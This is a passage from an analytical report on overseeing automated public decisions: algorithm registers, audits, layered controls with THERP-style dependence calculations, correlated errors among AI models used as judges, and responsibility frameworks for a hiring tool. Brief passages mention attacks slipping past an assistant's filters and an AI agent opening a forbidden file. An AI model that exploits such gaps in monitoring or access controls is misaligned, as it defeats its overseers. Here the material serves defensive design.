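Inspectors, journalists and campaigners can examine only the systems they know about. A public register lists systems with their owners and purposes, but governments often leave many out. For the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 organisations reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. Only 5% of these were in the Dutch Algorithm Register.

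The figure needs care because 167 of the systems were experiments and the organisations had already stopped using 141. That leaves at least 125, and even if all 22 registered systems were among them, the register would contain fewer than one in five. About two-thirds of the 433 systems mainly improved internal processes and had no direct effect on the public, so some omissions matter much less than others. But the Court relied on what organisations reported, so any system they forgot or concealed would be missing from both the register and the Court's total.

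The Court also found that organisations did not know whether 35% of the systems in use met expectations, sometimes because they had never set goals. For more than half of all the systems, they said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks. They classified most systems as "minimal risk". The Court saw an incentive to do so, because EU rules will impose extra conditions on high-risk systems.

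The public would learn little from even a complete register if its entries were as vague as many in Canada's. A useful entry would include the date of the last independent audit, the faults the auditors found and whether the organisation has repaired them. A government could make registration hard to skip by forbidding departments from paying vendors for unregistered decision systems.

### Green's proposal for approval before use

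Most of these bodies inspect a system after someone has decided to use it. Green wants the main check to come earlier. In addition to the public justification described above, he would bar an agency from using a high-stakes algorithm until the public or a democratically accountable body had reviewed and accepted the agency's case for it.

In the first stage, the agency must show that an algorithm belongs in the decision. Green would ban some uses outright, citing facial recognition and predictive policing as examples that scholars and communities consider unjust however accurate the software is. For other uses, whether an algorithm is appropriate depends on how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. To be trustworthy, an algorithm must have passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness, and its code, training data and development must be open to scrutiny.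 The standard is higher when a wrong prediction could do more harm.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide; the algorithm helps only if rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, mainly or alone | People decide; the algorithm helps only if rigorous research shows a benefit |

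Calculating a pension from fixed rules would probably belong in the bottom left cell. Deciding whether a child is safe at home requires much more discretion, so Green would start from human judgement even if the algorithm predicted well.

If people and software will make decisions together, the agency must also show that the combination works. Green suggests testing it first on lay people, which is quick and cheap, and then on the professionals who would use it. The agency should adopt the algorithm only if these experiments suggest that it improves decisions and that staff can oversee it. It also needs a plan for monitoring the algorithm's use afterwards, for example by comparing overrides across racial groups. Green wrote that no existing policy required such experiments before an algorithm was used.

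He bases the second stage on existing procedures. Under a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments need the City Council's approval before they use surveillance technology. Departments must publish a report on the technology's uses, effects and governance, which councillors discuss at an open meeting before they vote. State and federal agencies could follow the American notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and explains how the final version responds to them. Courts often examine whether the agency did so.

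The proposal would make it harder for leaders to blame a caseworker for a bad system, because they would have signed the justification for using it. The vote is its weakest part. Green calls robust public participation an open challenge and offers no evidence that council approval has reduced wrong decisions. A council that wants to save money could approve a poor system, especially if it harms few people or unpopular ones. The first stage seems more valuable, because it would produce test results that a court, a journalist or an opposition councillor could use even if the council approved the system.

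### Capture, delay and lack of expertise

All these bodies may be open to capture, where inspectors come to serve the organisations they inspect, perhaps because they depend on them for fees, information or future jobs. The Netherlands Court of Audit risked this when it consulted government organisations about its standards, since they could have argued for easy ones. Six of the nine algorithms still failed, which suggests that the consultation did not make the test too easy. For private auditors, a regulator could assign the firm and collect the fee from the employer, so that the firm would gain nothing by being lenient.

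Inspection is also slow. The Court examines three algorithms a year in its annual audit, according to a letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). At that rate, 125 systems would take more than 40 years. The Court can reduce the problem by choosing systems according to risk, and other organisations can apply its framework themselves. Approval before use can be selective too. If 20 of a city's 200 systems involve high stakes, a council that spends two hours on each of the 20 needs 40 hours.

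The objection that regulators lack expertise is harder to answer. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, argue that governments may have formal authority over digital systems without the technical means to use it. A regulator can require a company to be transparent and still be unable to judge whether it has been. Systems that give different outputs for the same input make this worse, because behaviour seen in one inspection may not recur in the next.

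Dutch audits partly answer the objection that algorithms are too opaque to inspect. *Understanding algorithms* (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2021) concluded that the algorithms it examined were not black boxes and could be analysed. The court's later audits found missing access lists, unclear contracts, a wrong setting and alerts whose outcomes nobody tracked. Inspectors can find such faults without understanding neural networks. But the 2021 report also noted that predictive and prescriptive algorithms were still under development, so its reassurance applies less to complex models and AI agents. To inspect an agent, auditors would at least need to run the same case many times and count how often the result changes.

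Shutting down a system can also do harm. The Netherlands Court of Audit pointed out that when the Dutch Social Insurance Bank switched off an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had to do more work by hand and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. An inspector should therefore consider whether restricting a system would protect people better than shutting it down.

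## How the layers combine, and where they fail together

An organisation can have automated checks, reviewers, appeals and outside inspectors and still not know how many wrong decisions get past all of them. The usual picture of layered protection is the Swiss cheese model, which James Reason proposed to explain accidents such as medical mishaps. Each barrier is a slice of cheese, its weaknesses are the holes, and harm occurs when the holes in every slice line up. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes holes that "open and close at random" and line up by chance.

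The random placement of the holes is an important premise. If the holes in each slice are independent of those in the others, an organisation can multiply the miss rates of its controls to find the share of errors that get through. If one cause opens holes in the same place in several slices, multiplying gives far too low a figure. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten protections that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If their failures always coincide, this happens 10% of the time, and nine of the protections add nothing.

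### Multiplying the miss rates

Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year, and 2,000 of them would be wrong without controls. An automated check misses 30% of these errors, so 600 get past it. Reviewers miss 40% of those, which leaves 240, and appeals miss half of the 240, which leaves 120.

Nuclear engineers have long worried about this calculation, because an operator who makes one mistake may be more likely to make the next. Their best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), from a 1983 handbook by Swain and Guttmann. It assigns a higher failure rate to a later action when an earlier one has failed. In the table, *k* is the later control's own miss rate.

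| Dependence | Miss rate after an earlier miss | Reviewers | Appeals | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | *k* | 40% | 50% | 120 |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*)/20 | 43% | 52.5% | 135 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*)/7 | 48.6% | 57.1% | 167 |
| High | (1 + *k*)/2 | 70% | 75% | 315 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100% | 600 |

With high dependence, for example, reviewers miss 70% of the 600 errors that reach them, leaving 420, and appeals miss 75% of those, leaving 315. With complete dependence, reviewers and appeals correct none of the errors that the automated check missed.

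The agency cannot work out the level of dependence from its reviewers' average miss rate. Suppose it tests them on all 2,000 errors and they miss 800 (40%). Those 800 could include 240 of the errors that the automated check missed, or 420. To find out how many, the agency has to test its reviewers on the errors that got past the check.

### Where the weights come from

All five formulas are versions of a single one, as Yang and Park (2026) show in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*:

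miss rate after an earlier miss = *d* + (1 − *d*) × *k*

Here *d* is the degree of dependence. THERP sets it at 5% for low dependence, one-seventh (about 14%) for moderate and 50% for high. These weights never had a documented technical basis. The handbook recommended revising them once data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades.

Yang and Park tried to estimate *d* from an experiment in which students operated a simulated nuclear plant during start-up. For eight pairs of actions, their estimates ranged from about 20% to 100%, all above THERP's "moderate" weight. The results are preliminary and may well be too high. In every pair shown, at least one student failed at both actions, and leaving out pairs without a joint failure would raise the estimates. Each pair had only 12 to 16 trials, and one of the 100% estimates rests on a single student. Yang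 and Park also took *k* from another method instead of measuring it.

Applying THERP to an organisation's controls is only an analogy. Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, point out that THERP's formulas describe small steps, such as pressing buttons and turning switches, where dependence is normal. For larger groups of tasks, they expect independence to be more common and want analysts to justify assuming dependence. The range from 120 to 600 therefore shows how much the assumed level of dependence affects the result, but it does not predict how many errors a real agency would miss.

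An agency can estimate its own *d* by rearranging the formula:

*d* = (*c* − *k*)/(1 − *k*)

where *c* is the share of the check's missed errors that reviewers also miss. If reviewers miss 55% of those errors, and would miss 40% if the two controls were independent, *d* is 0.15/0.60, or 25%. That is between moderate and high.

### Why controls miss the same errors

Two controls can fail together even if they never interact, because some cases are hard for both. Ghanem (2026) explains this in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* with a model by Eckhardt and Lee. In the model, the share of errors that both controls miss equals the product of their average miss rates plus a covariance, which is positive when the same cases are difficult for both.

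Suppose 1,500 of the agency's 2,000 errors occur in ordinary cases and 500 in unusual ones, such as those where parents share custody across a border.

| | Ordinary cases | Unusual cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by automated check | 20% | 60% | 30% |
| Missed by reviewers | 30% | 70% | 40% |
| Missed by appeals | 40% | 80% | 50% |
| Errors left | 36 | 168 | 204 |

The averages are unchanged, and the controls fail independently within each group, but 204 errors remain instead of 120. More than four-fifths of them affect people with unusual cases.

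Shared data makes the overlap worse. An officer who has only the record the software used will repeat its mistake, and so will an appeal body that receives only the officer's file. Whaley and Kelly trace dependence to a mistaken understanding that persists from one action to the next. In their example, operators at a nuclear plant disbelieve a reading that shows a loss of coolant. When the pumps later start to malfunction and alarms go off, the operators have to think again, so Whaley and Kelly treat the next action as independent of the first mistake. In a benefit agency, a recent payslip could have the same effect as the alarms, provided the reviewer does not dismiss it.

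Assigning a check to a different team, or running it much later, does not guarantee independence, because a whole organisation can hold the same false belief. If a benefit agency's manual wrongly counts a disability payment as income, the programmer, the trainer and the reviewer will all apply the mistake. Knight and Leveson found a similar problem in software in a 1986 experiment, where independently written programs for the same task failed together significantly more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that programmers with the same training tend to misread instructions in the same way, and that later work attributed the shared failures to gaps and ambiguities in the specification. A second team is therefore a poor check on instructions that both teams have to follow.

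A reviewer who sees the system's score before opening the file may adopt its mistake. One remedy is to have the reviewer decide first. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a version in which a person and an AI system judge each case separately, and a second person decides when they disagree. They compared this with showing people the AI's advice, using more than 41,000 existing human judgements from ten datasets on tasks including cancer diagnosis and predicting rearrest. Separate judgement was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

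However, separate judgement did about 12 points worse when the AI was wrong. The second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, whereas people who had disagreed with wrong advice kept their own answer 80% of the time. Separate judgement still did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases, and people who saw its advice often ignored it when it was correct. If the first person and the AI make the same mistake, no second person reviews the case. An agency that employs reviewers mainly to catch the system's errors should not assume that this arrangement will catch more of them.

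AI advice can make people's errors less alike. In an experiment on cancer diagnosis, *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) found that a measure of errors shared among participants fell from 47.1 to 25.7 when they had AI help during the task. Majority votes also came closer to the accuracy that independent errors would produce. These results compare participants only with one another, so they do not show how often participants shared the AI's mistakes.

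Controls that look separate on an organisation chart can depend on the same budget. Reason's model distinguishes active failures by front-line staff from latent ones, which include poor management decisions, according to *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide*. A latent failure can weaken several layers at once. Suppose one director funds both the reviewers and the appeals staff, and cuts both budgets to cover a shortfall. If reviewers then miss 60% of errors and appeals miss 70%, 252 errors remain instead of 120, even though neither team has influenced the other.

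### AI models that check other models

Using one AI model to check another is inexpensive, but buying the two from different companies may not make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

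Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real CVs in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly selected language model, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, since all the employers were filling the same job. But an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects has less chance of a fair assessment elsewhere than you would expect from the number of employers.

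Panels of models have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independence would predict fewer than one. Kohli converts the average correlation between the models' errors, *r*, into an effective number of independent votes:

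effective votes = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9/4.13). Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that above about 2.6. When all nine models gave the same answer, that answer was still wrong about 9% of the time.

Newer models' errors are not necessarily more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Their error correlation was 0.56, so together they are equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes. Adding weaker models to a panel of six leading ones raised that equivalent from 1.9 to 3.8 votes. Yet on that test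 the three strong models' majority vote was slightly more accurate than the mixed panel's (93.3% against 91.5%), so an organisation should not choose a control for its independence alone.

A different type of software may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically to make decisions, and found that their errors were correlated too. The results in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) are more encouraging. AI systems that looked for planted errors in astrophysics papers had similar success rates but caught noticeably different errors, with correlations between 0.2 and 0.54.

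Diversity can help even when the layers are not fully independent. Ghanem describes a 2026 study in which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents. Taking a majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another study, by Nogueira and colleagues, combining five models achieved less than half the improvement that independence would have allowed. Ghanem trusts conventional tools that test a fixed property more, because they do not share a language model's tendencies. For example, a simple program can check whether a payment matches the legal rate, though it cannot tell whether someone entered the right rate.

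### Measuring the overlap

The planted errors that earlier sections recommended for testing reviewers can make reviewers look better than they are, because the people who invent the errors may choose ones that staff find easy to recognise. To expose this, Ghanem proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on the system's own errors by its miss rate on independently planted errors. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. If reviewers miss 60% of the system's real errors and 40% of the planted ones, the ratio is 1.5.

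To calculate it, the agency needs some of the system's real errors, including ones its reviewers missed. It can find them by having experienced staff decide a random sample of closed cases afresh. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes a similar audit for hospitals, comparing a doctor's errors with a language model's on the same cases. That audit is still only a proposal, and it works only where someone can establish the right answer. The paper cites evidence from breast screening that lesions difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI, so even very different checkers share some blind spots.

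### Which controls can catch which errors

Dependence between controls matters only where at least two of them could catch the same error. The table gives judgements, not measured success rates, for a benefit agency whose controls all work as intended.

| Error | Technical | Organisational | Educational | Legal | Institutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's record is wrong | If two sources disagree | If a reviewer gets new evidence | If staff spot an implausible fact | If the person learns the reason and objects | Mainly after a complaint |
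| A programmer miscodes the law | Rarely | If staff decide sample cases from the law | If a caseworker knows the rule | One appeal corrects one case | If an auditor traces the calculation |
| Past labels are biased | Rarely; tests use the same labels | If validators relabel cases | If developers question the labels | Rarely; one person cannot see the pattern | If auditors can open case files |
| Applicants change after launch | Drift alarm | Repeated validation | If staff report odd results | Rarely | Often too late |
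| The system approves someone wrongly | If the claim breaks a coded rule | If staff sample approvals | If a caseworker notices | No; nobody appeals | If auditors sample approvals |
| A reviewer overrides a correct output | Logs can reveal a pattern | Second reading | Practice with feedback | If the override harms the person | If auditors sample overrides |
| An AI agent opens a forbidden file | Permission limits | If someone reads the logs | Rarely | Rarely; the person does not know | If auditors get the logs |

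Most entries begin with "if" because the control depends on something else, such as evidence, access or a person who objects. A row with several entries can also be weaker than it looks. Five controls might catch a wrong record, but all five fail if the agency, its reviewer and the tribunal rely on the same database and the person has no evidence to disprove the record.

Some errors have only one effective control, however many others are in place. Darapaneni and colleagues illustrate this with invented detection rates for an AI assistant. The first of three filters lets through 40% of one kind of attack, and the other two reduce that to 6%. But a request for a document the user isn't allowed to see passes all three every time, and a fourth filter would not help. Only a restriction on access to the document itself stops the request, and in their example that restriction fails 2% of the time.

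### Gaps created by definitions

A definition can exclude a system from a control before anyone looks for errors. The US bank guidance SR 26-2 excludes simple fixed rules from its definition of a model, and Canada's federal rules and the EU's AI Act can also leave out simple software. Each exclusion is based on the assumption that such software needs less scrutiny. An organisation could therefore leave a faulty rule out of its inventory, impact assessments and validation for the same reason. Article 22 of the GDPR still covers fixed rules, but it is limited to solely automated decisions.

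An organisation can close much of this gap by listing every piece of software that can refuse, delay or reduce something a person is entitled to, whatever technique the software uses. It can then test the simple rules against, for example, ten cases that an experienced official has worked out by hand.

Appeals catch only errors that people notice and contest. The share they correct is the product of three rates: how many wrongly treated people notice the error, how many of those appeal, and how many of the appeals succeed. If the three rates are equal, each must be about 80% for appeals to correct half of all errors. If only 30% of people notice, half of those appeal and 80% of the appeals succeed, the agency corrects 12% of the errors. In the opening example, 211 of the 240 errors that reach this stage would then remain, instead of 120.

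People also have no reason to contest a mistake in their favour. If half of the 240 remaining errors are wrong approvals, appeals can correct only some of the 120 wrong refusals. Even if they correct half of those, 180 errors remain. Appeals may also fail in the same cases as earlier controls. A claimant who could not find a document for the reviewer in time, or could not read the reviewer's letter, will probably struggle to appeal too.

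### How layers help and undermine one another

Logs prevent few errors by themselves, but audits and appeals depend on them, and staff can use them to extend the correction from one successful appeal to everyone with the same problem. Suppose 80 of the 240 errors that get past the reviewers come from one faulty rule. If appeals correct half of all errors, 120 remain, including 40 from that rule. If staff also use the first successful appeal to find the rule and search the logs for everyone it affected, they can correct those 40 too, leaving 80 errors in total.

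Layers weaken one another when each checker relies on the others. A caseworker with a long queue may approve a doubtful file because a supervisor will read it, while the supervisor assumes the caseworker has already telephoned the claimant. If a lone reader would miss 40% of errors, but two readers each miss 65% because they count on each other, the pair misses 42% (0.65 × 0.65) even if their failures are independent. With independent failures, the pair beats the lone reader only if each misses less than about 63%.

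There is little evidence on how much people relax when someone else is also checking. Skitka's two-person crews did no better than people working alone, but the second crew member had other work to do. SPAR-H, a nuclear safety method based on THERP, requires analysts to assume at least moderate dependence for the third error in a sequence of checks and at least high dependence for the fourth. Whaley and Kelly limit this rule to checkers who look over the operator's shoulder. They expect dependence when the checker and operator know and trust each other and the checker does not use a form.

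An agency can reduce this reliance by not telling the first reader which files will get a second reading, and by hiding the first reader's conclusion from the second reader. It should also report each reader's miss rate separately, because a combined figure would hide the fact that one reader approves everything if the other is careful.

### What extra layers cost

Every control that can stop a wrong decision can also stop a correct one. Two controls that wrongly stop shares *f*₁ and *f*₂ of correct decisions will together stop

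1 − (1 − *f*₁) × (1 − *f*₂)

if these mistakes are independent. Darapaneni and colleagues use this formula for their imaginary assistant, where two filters block 4.9% of legitimate requests.

Suppose the agency's automated check wrongly stops 3% of the 98,000 correct decisions, and reviewers wrongly stop 2% of the rest. The agency considers adding a second reader, before appeals, who would also wrongly stop 2% of the correct decisions that reach them.

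| Control | Errors caught | Correct decisions stopped | Correct decisions stopped per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check | 1,400 | 2,940 | 2.1 |
| Reviewers | 360 | 1,901 | 5.3 |
| Second reader, independent | 144 | 1,863 | 12.9 |
| Second reader, high dependence | 72 | 1,863 | 25.9 |

The second reader is as accurate as the first, but has fewer errors left to find and almost as many correct decisions to stop by mistake. Some of these mistaken stops may only delay a payment, while others may become wrongful refusals. If the second reading also adds two days to each of the roughly 93,400 decisions that reach it, claimants wait almost 187,000 extra days in total so that the agency can catch at most 144 errors.

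Selective use reduces the delay. In Berger and colleagues' method, a second person is necessary only when the first disagrees with the AI, which happened in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. The agency could also spend the money on a control that fails differently. Suppose staff telephoned claimants before refusing or stopping a payment, and the calls missed half of all errors, independently of the earlier controls. If all 240 remaining errors were wrongly refused or stopped payments, the calls would catch 120 of them. A second reader who missed only 40% of all errors, but whose misses depended heavily on the first reader's, would catch 72.

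## Who is responsible for which control

An agency that decides to telephone claimants before stopping their payments must also decide who makes the calls, and who can keep payments going if the callers fall behind. Otherwise the calls may appear in the agency's manual but never happen. Dividing this work is difficult because many people contribute to each automated decision, and some of them usually work for an outside company.

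### The problem of many hands

Suppose a hospital group's hiring software rejects a qualified nurse who spent two years caring for her father. The vendor's engineers trained the model on past hires, few of whom had career gaps. A personnel manager set the cut-off score, and a recruiter confirmed the rejection along with 60 others that morning. The engineers did not choose the cut-off, the manager did not know how the model treated career gaps, and the recruiter had one minute for each file.

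The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he rejected the two usual solutions, which are to hold either the person at the top or the whole organisation responsible. He preferred to judge each person by what they caused and whether they acted knowingly and freely. By that standard, the manager bears more responsibility than the recruiter, because she had time to ask about career gaps before setting the cut-off.

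An organisation can use the same standard to remove excuses in advance. If the manager must read a test report on career gaps before she sets the cut-off, she cannot later say she did not know what the test found.

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described many hands as one of four barriers to accountability for computer systems. She revisited all four with Cooper, Laufer and other colleagues in 2022. The other three are that developers may dismiss errors as unavoidable bugs, people may blame the computer as if it were a moral agent, and companies may own software without accepting liability for it. In the nurse's case, the vendor could call the treatment of career gaps a known limitation of machine learning, and its contract could exclude liability for hiring decisions. The recruiter could tell the nurse that "the system" had rejected her.

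### The moral crumple zone

The recruiter may get the blame anyway, because she was the last person to handle the file. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person takes the blame for the failure of a system they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

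Blaming the computer and blaming the recruiter both spare the people who chose the training data and the cut-off. An investigator can check whether the recruiter is a crumple zone, someone blamed for a failure she had little power to prevent, by working out what she would have had to do to avoid the mistake. If she would have had to telephone 60 applicants in an hour, disciplining her will not prevent the next wrong rejection. But she bears a real share of the responsibility if she had ten minutes and ignored a letter explaining the gap.

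### The three lines model, actor by actor

Many companies divide risk work using the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors last revised in 2020. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) explains the role of each actor.

The first line is the people who run a system. In the hospital group, these are the recruitment department and the staff who maintain the software. They must find, reduce and report the system's risks. Risk and compliance staff usually form the second line. They write policies and give the first line expert help, but they also monitor and challenge its work.

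Internal auditors, the third line, assess the work of the other two. The board delegates work to managers, oversees internal audit and answers to the owners or the public. Outside auditors and certification bodies can provide additional checks.

The first and second lines both belong to management, so a chief executive determined to launch a tool may have authority over everyone who objects to it. Internal auditors report to the board, which gives directors a source of information that executives do not control. A job title does not always show which line someone belongs to. Schuett places a legal team in the first line if it ensures that the company complies, and in the second if it only gives advice.

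### Schuett's case for the model, and its critics

Schuett recommends the model to companies that develop and deploy advanced AI, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. In 2023 he found no public sign that such companies had adopted it, although the largest had internal audit departments.

Schuett expects the model to expose gaps, such as a risk that two teams each assume the other is handling. He also expects internal auditors to find practices that look good on paper but do not work, and to give the board independent information. Outside auditors could inform the board too, but Schuett points out that they may lack context, companies may not want to show them sensitive research, and they usually see only a snapshot. He would use them in addition to internal auditors.

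Most of the criticism that Schuett reports comes from experience in finance. Arndorfer and Minto argue that companies have often rewarded first-line staff more for making profits than for reducing risks, and that second-line staff can be too close to first-line staff and lack the skills to challenge them. Others object to the cost of extra oversight. Davies and Zhivitskaya describe the worry that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". If that worry is justified, the model can recreate the problem of many hands.

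Another criticism is that the second line may see only what the first line chooses to show it. For example, if the recruitment department leaves disabled applicants out of its monthly report, risk staff and auditors who rely on that report will miss a fault that affects those applicants. They therefore need to draw their own samples from the logs.

In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of those who had heard of the model said that their organisation followed it. But Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The closest evidence concerns internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of units that had no audit. Their perception could be wrong, and the sample was small.

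Schuett acknowledges that his argument rests largely on plausibility. The model is useful for finding jobs that nobody has been assigned, but it does not replace testing the controls themselves.

### What Dutch public bodies reported

A Dutch study found that few people who manage the ethical risks of algorithms, such as discrimination, thought their organisations had divided up this work clearly. For *Embedding ethical AI risks in public sector risk management practice*, Sattlegger and Bharosa (2024) surveyed people doing this work in ministries, executive agencies and municipalities, and carried out 11 interviews. Of the 72 people who began the survey, 54 completed at least 70% of it.

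About 47% of respondents said their organisation used the three lines model, and another 20% expected it to do so. Several respondents added that the model existed only on paper. Organisations used it mainly for privacy and data security.

| Statement about the respondent's organisation | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-line duties are clearly assigned | 17% | 20% | 63% |
| It is clear who starts and carries out impact assessments | 41% | 15% | 43% |
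| It is clear who oversees those assessments and their quality | 24% | 28% | 48% |
| Staff know whom to ask for advice | 24% | 22% | 53% |
| Independent audits of risk management take place | 23% | 14% | 64% |

Sattlegger and Bharosa conclude that organisations have assigned first-line duties more clearly than other duties, citing bias reduction as an example. The table supports this only in part. Respondents were more positive about who carries out impact assessments than about who oversees them, but they agreed less with the general statement about first-line duties than with any other statement.

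The survey is good evidence that unclear duties occur, but it does not establish how common they are. Its percentages imply that about 46 people answered the question on first-line duties and eight agreed. Even with a random sample of that size, the true figure could plausibly be from 9% to 31%. This sample was not random, because the researchers approached suitable professionals, shared the survey through their networks and asked people to suggest others. The survey was anonymous, so several answers may describe the same organisation. Sattlegger and Bharosa therefore do not generalise from their results, which also date from early 2024.

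### A responsibility table for one hiring tool

An organisation can look for unclear duties by writing down, for each control, who performs it, who answers for the result, who can stop the system, and who must be told about a problem. The table shows one possible assignment of these roles for the hospital group, which buys its hiring software from a vendor.

| Control | Performs it | Answers for it | Can stop the system | Must be told |
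|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on application data | Vendor's engineers | Hospital's data manager | Data manager | Recruiters |
| Validation before launch and after updates | Analysts outside the project | Head of risk | Head of risk | Head of recruitment and vendor |
| Monthly disparity test | Hospital's data analysts | Head of recruitment | Head of recruitment | Legal and risk teams |
| Review of proposed rejections | Recruiters | Head of recruitment | Head of recruitment; a recruiter can hold one case | Data analysts, if a pattern appears |
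| Recruiter training | Personnel trainers | Personnel director | Personnel director | Head of recruitment |
| Limits on access to files | Security team | Head of security | Head of security | Privacy team and vendor |
| Notices and appeals | Staff outside recruitment | Personnel director | Personnel director | Applicant and data analysts |
| Internal audit | Internal auditors | Head of internal audit | Board | Board's audit committee |

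In every row except the last, the person responsible for a control can also stop the system. Auditors can't, because they would lose some of their independence if they helped to run it, so they need a quick route to the board instead.

The vendor's engineers perform the data checks, but a hospital employee is responsible for them. The hospital cannot discipline the engineers, so the data manager should test their work, for example by submitting 20 applications with deliberate mistakes.

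Several people can stop the software because an unnecessary stop adds a few days of work, while failing to stop it when necessary could keep many applicants from getting a job. To prevent confusion, the hospital can let any of the listed people stop the software but require the personnel director's approval to restart it.

### When the person who answers cannot stop the system

Suppose the hospital group receives 2,000 applications a week. The vendor installs an update that makes the software treat part-time work as a gap in employment, and the software begins to reject 60 qualified people a week. The analysts notice this in the first week and tell the head of recruitment, who is accountable for the disparity test.

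If the head of recruitment can suspend the software within one working day, it will wrongly reject about 12 more people. If only the operations director can suspend it, and he considers such requests at a monthly meeting that is four weeks away, it will wrongly reject another 240 people, even though the control detected the fault on time. The head of recruitment will then have to explain to the board why her department kept using software it knew was faulty. A manager can therefore become a moral crumple zone too.

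The operations director may have good reason to hesitate. Without the software, recruiters would have to read 2,000 applications a week. At three minutes each, that takes 100 hours, or nearly three full-time posts. The hospital needs a more practical fallback, such as returning to the version before the update.

If senior managers insist on keeping the power to stop the software, they can set a deadline for answering requests to stop it. For example, if the head of recruitment made a written request, the software would stop automatically after 24 hours unless the operations director refused in writing and gave reasons. The director would then be responsible for the consequences of keeping it running.

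### Chief AI officers and other senior posts

Some organisations appoint a chief AI officer, an executive who oversees AI across all departments. This gives the board one person to question, and that person can notice when the hiring, rota and payroll systems all contain the same error.

Appointing an AI officer can also make responsibility less clear. Schuett places ultimate responsibility for AI risks with the executives in charge of product development or research, and warns that splitting it between several executives can dilute it. In the hospital group, the personnel director and the AI officer might each assume that the other is responsible for the hiring software. A simple division would make the personnel director responsible for every hiring decision, and the AI officer responsible for the inventory, common standards and faults that affect several departments.

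A chief AI officer who approves systems should not earn a bonus for launching them, and the same applies to a validator. The role should also cover systems that run on fixed rules, which a remit limited to AI would leave out.

Sattlegger and Bharosa's respondents described someone in a similar post, the ethics officer, who advises project teams and raises awareness. They considered this person crucial in organisations with little experience of AI ethics. But the officers emphasised that they only advise and do not supervise. The experts who support them often have their main job elsewhere in the organisation. An ethics officer who finds the fault in the hiring software may therefore depend on someone else to stop its use.

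### Coordinating privacy, security, legal, personnel and data teams

A disparity test can involve all of these teams. Data analysts need each applicant's age and ethnicity, which the privacy team would prefer not to keep. The security team wants to restrict access to the logs, and lawyers may fear that a bad result will become evidence in a lawsuit. The personnel department wants to start hiring. Each team has a reasonable concern, but if any of them can block the test and none has a duty to carry it out, the hospital may never run it.

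Sattlegger and Bharosa found little coordination of this kind. Organisations carried out bias tests separately from other ethical assessments. The researchers warn that assessments of bias, privacy and the algorithm may reach conflicting conclusions, which the first line has to reconcile. Some organisations gave the work to existing privacy officers, who tended to put privacy above other values. Privacy law and discrimination require different expertise, so it is risky to assume that a privacy officer can cover both.

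The hospital could make the personnel director responsible for getting the test done, and require any team that objects to propose a lawful alternative. The privacy team might suggest keeping ethnicity in a separate file that only two analysts can open. The lawyers could decide how long to keep the results, but should not be able to block the test just because it might reveal discrimination.

Coordination can also save time. Five teams that each need two weeks to review a new tool will take ten weeks if they work one after another, but only three if they start together and meet in the third week to settle disagreements.

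### Dividing the work between vendor and deployer

The vendor and the deployer each need information from the other to judge the tool properly. The vendor knows how it trained the model and what each update changed, while the deployer knows what the job requires, where it set the cut-off and whom it hired.

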